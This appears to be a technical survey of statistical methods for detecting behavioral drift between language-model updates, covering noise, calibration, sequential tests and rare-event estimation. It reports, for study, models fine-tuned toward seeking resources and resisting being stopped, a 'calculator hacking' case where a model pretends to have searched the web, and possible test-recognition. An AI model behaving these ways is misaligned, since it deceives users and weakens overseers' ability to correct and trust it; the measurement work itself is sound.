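Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0 this ratio was .24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and .09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly rewording the prompts raised it to .57 and .27, and at temperature 0.7 nearly every run gave a new answer. Answers that differ in wording count as distinct even if they mean the same thing, so the figures show little about behavior.

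Scores also vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested programming agents in twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, running each combination ten times on the same 500 tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an apparent three-point gain from an update may be noise. Scores on small tests vary most. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, found that almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point across three runs, but the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one test with 100 questions.

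Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores steadier in Bjarnason's runs, and it changed what the agents could do. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against the practice and gives an example in which it triples the minimum variance of the scores, from 1/12 to 1/4. The example assumes that a model's chances of success on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that temperature 0 pushes each chance to either 0 or 1.

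### One question in six wordings

Kaplan's October 2026 preprint, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a behavioral test as a measuring instrument that needs checking before anyone trusts it. Kaplan adapted the method from one he had used a month earlier to test cheaper ways of running a model, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026).

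The October study tests two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. One set of 30 questions covers self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task does not need. Another 30 cover whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. A second model wrote six paraphrases of each of these questions, giving 180 probes per set. The last set has 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, without paraphrases. A judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labels every reply. The aligned rate is the share of replies that get the label Kaplan chose in advance as the good one.

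Asking each question in several paraphrases keeps one odd phrasing from deciding the result. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) showed in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shifts the answers of every model they tried, older ones such as GPT-2 more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But replies to six paraphrases of a question are correlated, because a model that seeks extra access in one wording will probably do so in another. In Kaplan's data this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that upper end, a tester who counted every reply as independent would report margins of error that are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

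Kaplan therefore treats the question as the unit. For each one, he subtracts the reference model's aligned rate from the new model's, then averages over all $S$ questions:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(a_s^{\text{new}} - a_s^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $a_s$ is the aligned rate on the six wordings of question $s$. Pairing the answers this way cancels out differences in question difficulty that affect both models. The margin of error comes from drawing 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, recalculating $\hat d$, and doing this 10,000 times to see how widely $\hat d$ varies.

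### The null test

A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero whatever the judge's biases, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 versions of the models. On self-interest, the differences between the two samples averaged 0.6 points, and their typical size was about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for 1 version on accepting oversight and for none on harmful requests.

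A judge that labeled replies by tossing a coin would also pass this test, so passing does not prove that the method measures anything. The test also misses noise that both samples share. When Kaplan measured the unmodified Qwen again on a different rented server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3. Most of that gap came from replies that took no clear position. This is another reason to rerun an old snapshot alongside the new one instead of relying on its stored score.

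Software bugs can also look like drift. In his September study, Kaplan included a version of the model that ran through different code but was mathematically guaranteed, if the code was correct, to produce the same distribution of answers. During development, this version exposed two bugs that he would otherwise have mistaken for changes in quality.

### Drift at known doses

Researchers can test a drift measure by causing drift of a known strength, as one tests a scale with a known weight. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

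He compares each version with the one trained only on correct answers, because training on harmless data also changes behavior. Training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning switched off. In a comparison with the unmodified models, those drops would have looked like effects of the harmful advice.

In a preliminary run, the average again hid a change. Fully harmful training lowered Qwen's aligned rate by 2.6 points across seven kinds of behavior, which was within the noise, but the rate for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two behaviors that had moved most, a sensible precaution because the largest of seven results is often partly luck. On the new questions, the rate for self-interest fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

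He also measured how much of the noise came from the judge, by having it label 600 replies a second time, and how much came from the models, using the null test. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. Even where the judge's share was 16%, making it perfectly consistent would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, whereas doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, and on a separate test of medical advice, the same judge recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

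### The smallest change a test can find

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test would catch with a stated probability, usually 80%. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a result counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to land beyond that line, the true change must lie another 0.84 standard errors past it:

$$\text{MDC} = (1.96 + 0.84)\times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

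A tester who wants to catch 90% of such changes needs 3.24 standard errors. Kaplan reports these limits, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

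The limits differ mainly because the models start at different rates, and a yes-or-no answer varies most when the rate is near 50%. Qwen gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on, and Llama about 63%, so the variance of a single reply is almost five times as large for Llama. However, Qwen's high starting rate leaves almost no room to measure improvement.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. To detect a 5-point change in Llama, Kaplan would need about $30 \times (10.8/5)^2 = 140$ questions instead of 30. The harmful-request set has only 35 questions, so it could miss a drop of 10 points or more. Detecting changes in rare behaviors takes much larger samples.

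### When a test finds nothing

A result that is not significant can mean that nothing changed or that the test was too weak to detect a change. An equivalence bound separates the two by showing how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan computes it by finding the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. He uses 90% because he tests two claims, that the drift is not too far up and that it is not too far down, each at the 5% level.

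With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice drifted by −1.2 points on self-interest, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The whole interval is within 5 points of zero, so a tester who cares only about changes of 5 points or more can treat the two versions as equivalent. With reasoning off and 25% harmful advice, the drift was −4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither change is significant in an ordinary test, but in the second case a fall of nine points remains possible.

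The threshold should be set before the data are seen, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick a threshold that it passes. Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" while planning but did not formally fix that figure before measuring. In September he had set his limit in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. The bounds also do not account for differences of up to 3 points between servers, which matter for some of the comparisons made with reasoning on.

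A bound covers only the replies the judge saw. Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the unmodified Qwen's conversation before each probe. Self-interest stayed within 2.5 points, but the model left 55 of 790 probes unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. With correct examples in the prompt, it answered every probe.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's most surprising result comes from running the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen with reasoning switched off. The table shows the drift in self-interest, in points, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

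| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful data, the drift is about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off, even though the weights, questions and judge are the same. This difference is far larger than the noise. A model can therefore pass a test in its default setting and fail it when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. Companies do change such settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

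A little reasoning removed most of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. With 75% harmful data, drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence, cut the drift from 23 points to about 15, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

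Kaplan concludes that the drift was there all along and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. He cites measurements of the model's internal activations, taken before any reasoning. Along a direction associated with power-seeking, the activations of the model trained on 75% harmful data had shifted 71% as far as those of the model trained on 100%. But training on correct advice produced a shift about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content, so a shift in this direction is weak evidence of harm by itself. The training examples also contained no reasoning. They may have taught Qwen new habits for direct answers while leaving its behavior after reasoning mostly unchanged, in which case the model has a different disposition in each setting and neither is the true one underlying the other. Kaplan lists this as one of three possible explanations. Fine-tuning on examples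 that include reasoning would test it.

The 1-point figure also depends on how he handled unfinished replies. In the main runs, when Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. This excluded the longest deliberations, where more of the drift seems to occur. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and forced an answer, the drift at 75% was 4.4 points, which was large enough to detect.

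Kaplan's 30-point gap may not appear in other models. The study covers two models of 8 and 9 billion weights, both far smaller than leading commercial systems, and most doses had only one training run. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately by training on bad advice, which is quite different from training on the reactions of Cursor's users, and he did not test any company's actual updates. His questions look like tests, and he cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognizes one. Nobody has peer-reviewed or independently repeated the work. The evidence still justifies testing a reasoning model in both settings, since the second run takes little extra effort.

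### Testing after every update

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for about one unchanged snapshot in twenty. Cursor's five-hour cycle can produce 144 snapshots in 30 days, and a team that tested each one would get about 7 false alarms if none had changed. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false alarms that month would be $0.95^{144}$, less than one in a thousand.

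One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 144, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the month below 5%. A result must then lie about 3.6 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. The minimum detectable change rises from 2.8 standard errors to 4.4. Kaplan's best limit of 3.2 points would become about 5, or he would need two and a half times as many questions to keep it at 3.2. The correction also requires a fixed number of tests, but updates have no planned end.

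The same problem arises within a single test if the tester checks the results after every few replies and stops as soon as they seem significant. False alarms then occur much more than 5% of the time.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against the claim that a model has not changed, and a tester may check it at any time. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against that claim on each new reply. If the claim is true, the odds are fair, so the money does not grow on average. If the money grows a great deal, the claim is probably false.

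Suppose a model used to flatter users in 10% of replies, and a tester who suspects the rate is now 20% bets on it, starting with 1 unit of money. Each reply multiplies the money by the reply's probability at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the old rate. The multiplier is .20/.10 = 2 for a flattering reply and .80/.90 ≈ .89 for any other. At the old rate, the average multiplier is .10 × 2 + .90 × (.80/.90) = 1, so the bet is fair. After 30 replies, the tester has about 0.75 if 4 were flattering and about 43 if 9 were.

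Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how often luck can produce such a sum. If $W_t$ is the money after $t$ replies and nothing has changed, then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha$$

The left side is the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$, however long the betting goes on. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the tester raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. She can check the total after every reply and stop whenever she likes.

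Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a test for comparing a current model with a fixed baseline. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1. The update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $b_t$ is the baseline's score, $b'_t$ is the current model's score, and $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier replies which scores one model gets more often than the other. If the two models behave alike, the $\phi$ terms cancel on average and the gambler makes nothing. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ charges a fee on every bet, so that a change too small to matter does not pay.

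The researchers fine-tuned three open models to weaken their safety training and scored how toxic the replies were. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared an unchanged model with itself. They ran that check only 24 times per model, so it only roughly supports the test's false-alarm guarantee, which rests on the mathematics. The test detects changes in the overall distribution of scores and, as the researchers note, is not designed for a change confined to a few unusual prompts.

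Starting a new e-process for each snapshot would bring back the monthly false alarms, since each one carries its own 5% risk. Instead, one process can run through all the releases, because fair bets made one after another multiply into a fair bet (*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, 2026). The 5% risk then applies to the whole series of updates.

The drawback is that the gambler loses most of the money during a long period without change. In the flattery example, 100 replies at the old rate typically reduce it to about 0.03 units. If the rate then doubles, an alarm takes about 150 replies instead of 67. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) links monitoring to an older field, change-point detection, which balances false alarms against delay. A 1954 method by the statistician E. S. Page in effect restarts the bet whenever the money falls below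 its starting value. This shortens the delay, but a false alarm becomes certain if monitoring continues long enough. If the judge may also change, a tester needs a second process to monitor the judge, as *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes.

### Which snapshot to compare with

A rolling reference compares each snapshot with the one before it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, uses one, defining drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering instead of abstaining. This measure identifies requests worth examining, but it also needs a null test, because an unchanged model's outcomes can vary between runs. In Kaplan's September study, two samples from one unmodified model were both correct or both incorrect on only 31 of 40 hard problems, a "drift" of about 22% without an update.

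A rolling reference can also miss a gradual decline, like the invented one in Composer's editing rate. Suppose each of twenty updates lowers the aligned rate by one point, and the test has a minimum detectable change of 8 points, as Kaplan's self-interest test does on Qwen with reasoning off. A fixed reference compares every snapshot with the one from before the first update, so by the last update it compares rates that are 20 points apart.

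| After update | True fall since the start | Chance of an alarm, previous snapshot as reference | Chance of an alarm, first snapshot as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 4 points | 6% | 29% |
| 8 | 8 points | 6% | 80% |
| 12 | 12 points | 6% | 99% |
| 20 | 20 points | 6% | almost 100% |

The rolling test's alarm rate of 6% is barely above the 5% an unchanged model would produce, so the test gives almost no sign of a twenty-point fall. Equivalence bounds do not solve this, because the changes they allow can add up. Twenty updates that each stay within 3 points of the last could move the model by 60 points.

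With a fixed reference, intended changes accumulate too, so after a few months of deliberate improvements, every snapshot differs from the original and triggers the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites work on groups of agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents keep learning.

A developer can run both comparisons, using the previous snapshot to catch sudden faults and a frozen one to catch slow drift. When the frozen snapshot becomes too old to be useful, the developer can run it and its replacement on the same questions, record the difference, and add it to the drift later measured against the replacement. Without that record, each change of frozen snapshot resets the measured drift to zero.

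## Detecting changes in rare behaviors

Suppose an assistant urges users to stop taking prescribed medicine in one conversation out of 10,000, and an update doubles that rate. If the assistant has ten million conversations a day, such replies rise from 1,000 a day to 2,000. A developer who runs 1,000 test conversations on each snapshot will probably see none before or after the update.

| True rate | Expected cases in 1,000 conversations | Chance of seeing none |
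|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

Both tests come back clean 74% of the time.

A clean test does put a ceiling on the rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no cases in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

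If a behavior never appears in $n$ independent conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 conversations without the behavior, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times an old rate of 1 in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, a tester needs about $3/p$ conversations, where $p$ is the behavior's rate, or 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

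### The cost of seeing a doubling

Seeing one case is much easier than showing that the rate has changed. The minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors at 80% power, so the tester needs enough conversations to make the gap between the two rates that large:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.0003}{0.0001^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

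Detecting a doubling in a behavior that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 235,000 conversations from each snapshot, with about 24 cases expected before the update and 47 after it. Testing every snapshot for a month, with an update every five hours, requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number to nearly 600,000. A behavior ten times rarer needs ten times as many conversations. These figures assume a judge that makes no errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean replies would produce ten false cases for every real one at the rate before the update.

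Even a developer that can test on its own traffic faces these limits. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in stored user conversations. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, which is also the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 100,000 conversations with no misbehavior. They add that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

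### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A model that refuses a question once may answer it on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this to get information from tests in which a rare behavior never appeared. It estimates each question's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply shows the behavior, and then examines how this probability grows among the riskiest questions as the test gets larger.

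They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, because extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions:

$$\psi_n = c + d\,\ln n$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score one would expect for the riskiest of $n$ questions. The researchers fit $c$ and $d$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. For example, if the riskiest question in 100 had a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 had a probability of $10^{-4}$, the exponent would have shrunk by a third, and the line would imply that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in $n$.

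| Number of questions | Probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with 100,000 generated questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of how often a question would exceed a given risk were typically off by a factor of six or seven. Errors that large would hide a doubling of the true value. Comparing two snapshots on the same questions might cancel some of the error, but the researchers did not try this.

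An update can change the slope of the fitted line. Suppose the riskiest question in 1,000 still has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) probability of producing the behavior, but each tenfold increase in the number of questions now halves the exponent. The riskiest question in 100,000 then has a probability of 1 in 10, whereas the old slope gives 1 in 60. Refitting the line on the new snapshot corrects the forecast.

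Refitting doesn't help when the new failures are confined to a few questions unlike the rest. If an update makes the model misbehave every time on one question in 10,000 and hardly changes it elsewhere, the rate of a behavior that occurred 1 time in 10,000 doubles. A fresh test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing none of the questions that now cause failures, in which case the forecast stays roughly the same.

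To save computation, the researchers measured risk in most of their experiments as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. An update that changed the model's phrasing could lower that probability while leaving the model just as willing to help. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used keywords to check for useful instructions. The forecasts held up there but required at least 100 replies to each question.

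### Oversampling the risky cases

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies by drawing risky cases more often than they really occur, then giving each one less weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of case $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ is its probability under the tester's sampler, and $f(x)$ is 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

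Suppose the bad medical advice occurs only when users mention side effects. These are 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the assistant gives the advice in 10% of them, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester draws half of a 1,000-conversation sample from this group and half from the rest. Each side-effect conversation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. The tester expects 50 cases of bad advice, which gives an estimated overall rate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. To detect an increase from 10% to 20% within the group, she needs about 200 side-effect conversations from each snapshot, instead of 235,000 conversations sampled at random.

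Suppose that the update leaves the side-effect conversations alone but introduces the same advice in 10% of conversations about herbal remedies, which are also 1 in 1,000. This doubles the true rate. The old sampler draws a herbal conversation about once in 2,000 draws, so 95% of the time the sample of 1,000 contains no herbal conversation with the advice, and the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000. When one does appear, it has a weight of 2 and the estimate jumps to 21 in 10,000. The average over many repeats is correct, which is why statisticians call the method unbiased, but a tester who runs it once will usually miss the change.

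Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the sampler matches the distribution of interest. If an update raises $D$ from 5 to 8, the number needed grows from about 150 to about 3,000. With too few samples, the estimate will probably be too low, according to a bound in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026). Reusing the old snapshot's sampler is therefore likely to make the new snapshot look safer than it is.

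Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known rates. They fed random strings of tokens to three very small models and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They found the true rates, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about four billion inputs, and gave each method only 65,536 inputs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, was the most accurate.

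Before scoring, however, they rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the true rates are unknown in deployment. Without the rescaling, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. One could fit the formula on an old snapshot whose rates are known and apply it to the next snapshot, but neither paper tests this. Zero estimates are particularly hard to correct because the formula turns them all into the same value, however common the behavior has become.

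Wu and Hilton's other approach uses the model's internal activations to avoid estimates of zero. It splits the activations from each ordinary input into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the rare token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates the probability of the rarest events. An update that changed how the parts vary together would change the size of that error.

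Angell, Singhal and colleagues extended the estimation of rare outputs from single tokens to whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They made an unsafe copy of each model by altering the activations linked to refusal, sampled replies from the copy, and weighted them by how likely the original was to write them. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method needs access to the model's weights. The researchers also tuned the copy separately for each model, and a developer would have to do the same for each snapshot.

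One precaution is to draw part of the sample from the unaltered distribution. In the medical example, half was drawn this way, so no case could have a weight much above 2. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) does this while training a sampler to look for math problems that a model gets wrong. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling because the errors were concentrated. In one family of problems, 82% of the mistakes by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came in versions containing the fraction 2/7. If an update fixed those mistakes but caused errors with another fraction, the old sampler would spend most of its runs on problems the model now solves. The unaltered part of the sample would still reach the new errors, but no more efficiently than uniform sampling.

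### Searching for prompts that raise the rate

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, finds failures that random sampling would take years to reach, but it does not measure how often those failures occur. Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice and can also miss common ones by testing the wrong inputs.

The number of cases found depends heavily on the search method. Angell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful questions. Only 1.6% of the questions got a harmful reply when they took the model's most likely answer, but 74% got at least one when they drew 10,000 replies per question. A team that drew more replies when testing a newer version could wrongly conclude that the update had made the model far more harmful. Rewording a question can also change the result. For one question, the estimated chance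 of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model rephrased the question without any adversarial trick.

Many searches use a language model to write the prompts, and that model gets updated too. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku as prompt writers with the same computing budget. In some settings, one model's best prompts were more than a hundred times as likely to work as the other's.

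To separate the model from the search, a tester can run both versions of the search on both snapshots with the same budget. These numbers of successful prompts per 1,000 attempts are invented:

| | Old snapshot | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Search used in March | 12 | 11 |
| Search used in June | 29 | 30 |

A team that compared March's result with June's would report a rise from 12 to 30, almost all of which came from the better search. A team could also wrongly report a drop if the developer had trained the new snapshot to refuse the prompts that the March search found. Rerunning that search would find fewer cases even if users could still get the same replies with other wordings.

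*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a search that finds rare behavior and estimates its probability. The search starts with random prompts, keeps the share whose replies are worst, makes small variations on those prompts that are still at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst 10% in each of three rounds and 20% of the final group crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The paper applies this to very long and repetitive replies in twelve models, including GPT-5.4, with as few as 200 prompts. The search starts afresh on every snapshot, so it doesn't depend on results from the old one. But it needs mild cases that lead toward severe ones, so it can miss a failure that appears without warning. The random prompts are also unlike what people type, and the paper says that its estimates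 are not rates in deployment.

A developer could instead keep a fixed set of difficult prompts and use past releases to estimate how scores on it translate into real rates. Williams and colleagues tested this on nine kinds of prohibited content. They fitted the relationship on earlier GPT-5 models, used it to predict rates for GPT-5.4, and compared the predictions with those from the simulated conversations. The fitted relationship was more accurate than the simulations for three of the five kinds whose real rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but less accurate for all four that had changed more. Nine is a small sample, but in this test the fitted relationship compared worst with simulation on the larger changes, which are the ones a tester most needs to detect.

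The simulation underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

### Filtering real traffic

After release, a developer has millions of real conversations, and running a strong judge on all of them would cost too much. A cheaper filter, such as a small classifier, can pick out suspicious ones. Suppose the filter scans ten million conversations containing 1,000 bad replies and flags 100,000 conversations, which include 800 of the bad replies. The judge reads a random tenth of the flagged conversations and finds about 80 bad replies, so the developer estimates that the filter caught about 800. If earlier checks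 showed that the filter catches 80% of bad replies, the developer divides 800 by 0.8 and gets about 1,000, the correct total.

After the update there are 2,000 bad replies, but the new model words its advice more subtly, so the filter catches only 40% of them. That is 800, the same number as before, and the old correction again turns it into 1,000. The dashboard therefore shows no change even though the rate has doubled.

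To notice the change, the developer has to read a large sample of the conversations that the filter passed. Those 9.9 million conversations now contain 1,200 bad replies, so by the rule of three, the developer would have to read about 25,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reply.

A more robust design gives every conversation a known chance of reaching the judge and weights each case the judge finds by the inverse of that chance. The judge might read 1 in 10 flagged conversations and 1 in 90 of the rest, about 120,000 in all. After the update, it would find about 80 flagged cases, each counting for 10, and 13 unflagged ones, each counting for 90, for a total of about 2,000. A filter that catches less makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the estimate needs no correction from the old snapshot, which could be out of date. This design would detect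 the doubling roughly 75% of the time, with about half as many conversations as plain sampling needs to detect it 80% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for the rarest failures, but only as future work.

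## Comparing the full range of outputs from two snapshots

If an update changes a model in a way nobody thought to measure, a tester may have a collection of text from each snapshot but no score to compare. Statistical distances measure how different the collections are, so they can show that a model has changed before anyone knows how.

### When replies fall into a few types

Suppose a tester asks an assistant many times what to do about a headache. Each time, it suggests a home remedy, recommends seeing a doctor, or asks a question. The old snapshot gives these replies with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

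Total variation is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. With $P$ for the old snapshot and $Q$ for the new one,

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i| = \frac{.1 + 0 + .1}{2} = .10$$

One reply in ten would have to change type to turn the old mix into the new one.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities by their ratio:

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i} = .5\ln\frac{.5}{.6} + .3\ln\frac{.3}{.3} + .2\ln\frac{.2}{.1} \approx .047$$

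The divergence of the new mix from the old one is about .047 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, while the divergence of the old mix from the new one is .040. A tester who bets against "no change" can use the first figure to estimate how long an alarm will take. If she bets on exactly the right new mix, the logarithm of her money grows by .047 per reply on average, so she reaches the alarm level of 20 units after about 63 replies.

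Suppose there is also a fourth type of reply, dangerous advice such as taking a triple dose of painkillers. An update raises its share from 0.1% to 0.5% and lowers the share of home remedies by 0.4 percentage points. Dangerous advice becomes five times as common, but total variation is only .004 and the divergence is about .004 nats. The harmless shift toward asking questions had 25 times the total variation and 12 times the divergence. Even with a perfect judge and a perfectly chosen bet, the tester would need about 740 replies to raise an alarm about the increase in dangerous advice.

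Both measures also need replies that repeat. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so if every distinct text counts as its own type, two samples from an unchanged model have a total variation near 1. The divergence is infinite if the new sample contains a reply missing from the old one. Evaluators therefore have to group replies into broader types first, and the measures then miss any change within a type.

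### Distances between whole texts

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the sorting by scoring how similar any two replies are. The scoring function $k(y,y')$ is called a kernel. MMD compares the similarity of replies from the same snapshot with the similarity of replies from different snapshots:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,[k(y,y')]$$

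Many textbooks call this quantity the squared MMD. It is 0 when the two snapshots behave alike, because a reply then resembles the other snapshot's replies as much as its own snapshot's.

The kernel determines which differences count. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared three kernels. One gives a 1 to identical texts and a 0 to all others. On the headache types, it yields an MMD of .02 for the shift toward questions and .00003 for the rise in dangerous advice. It is nearly useless for small samples of long texts, which may contain no two identical replies. Another kernel counts every string of tokens that two replies share. With enough samples it will detect any difference, but it is slow to compute.

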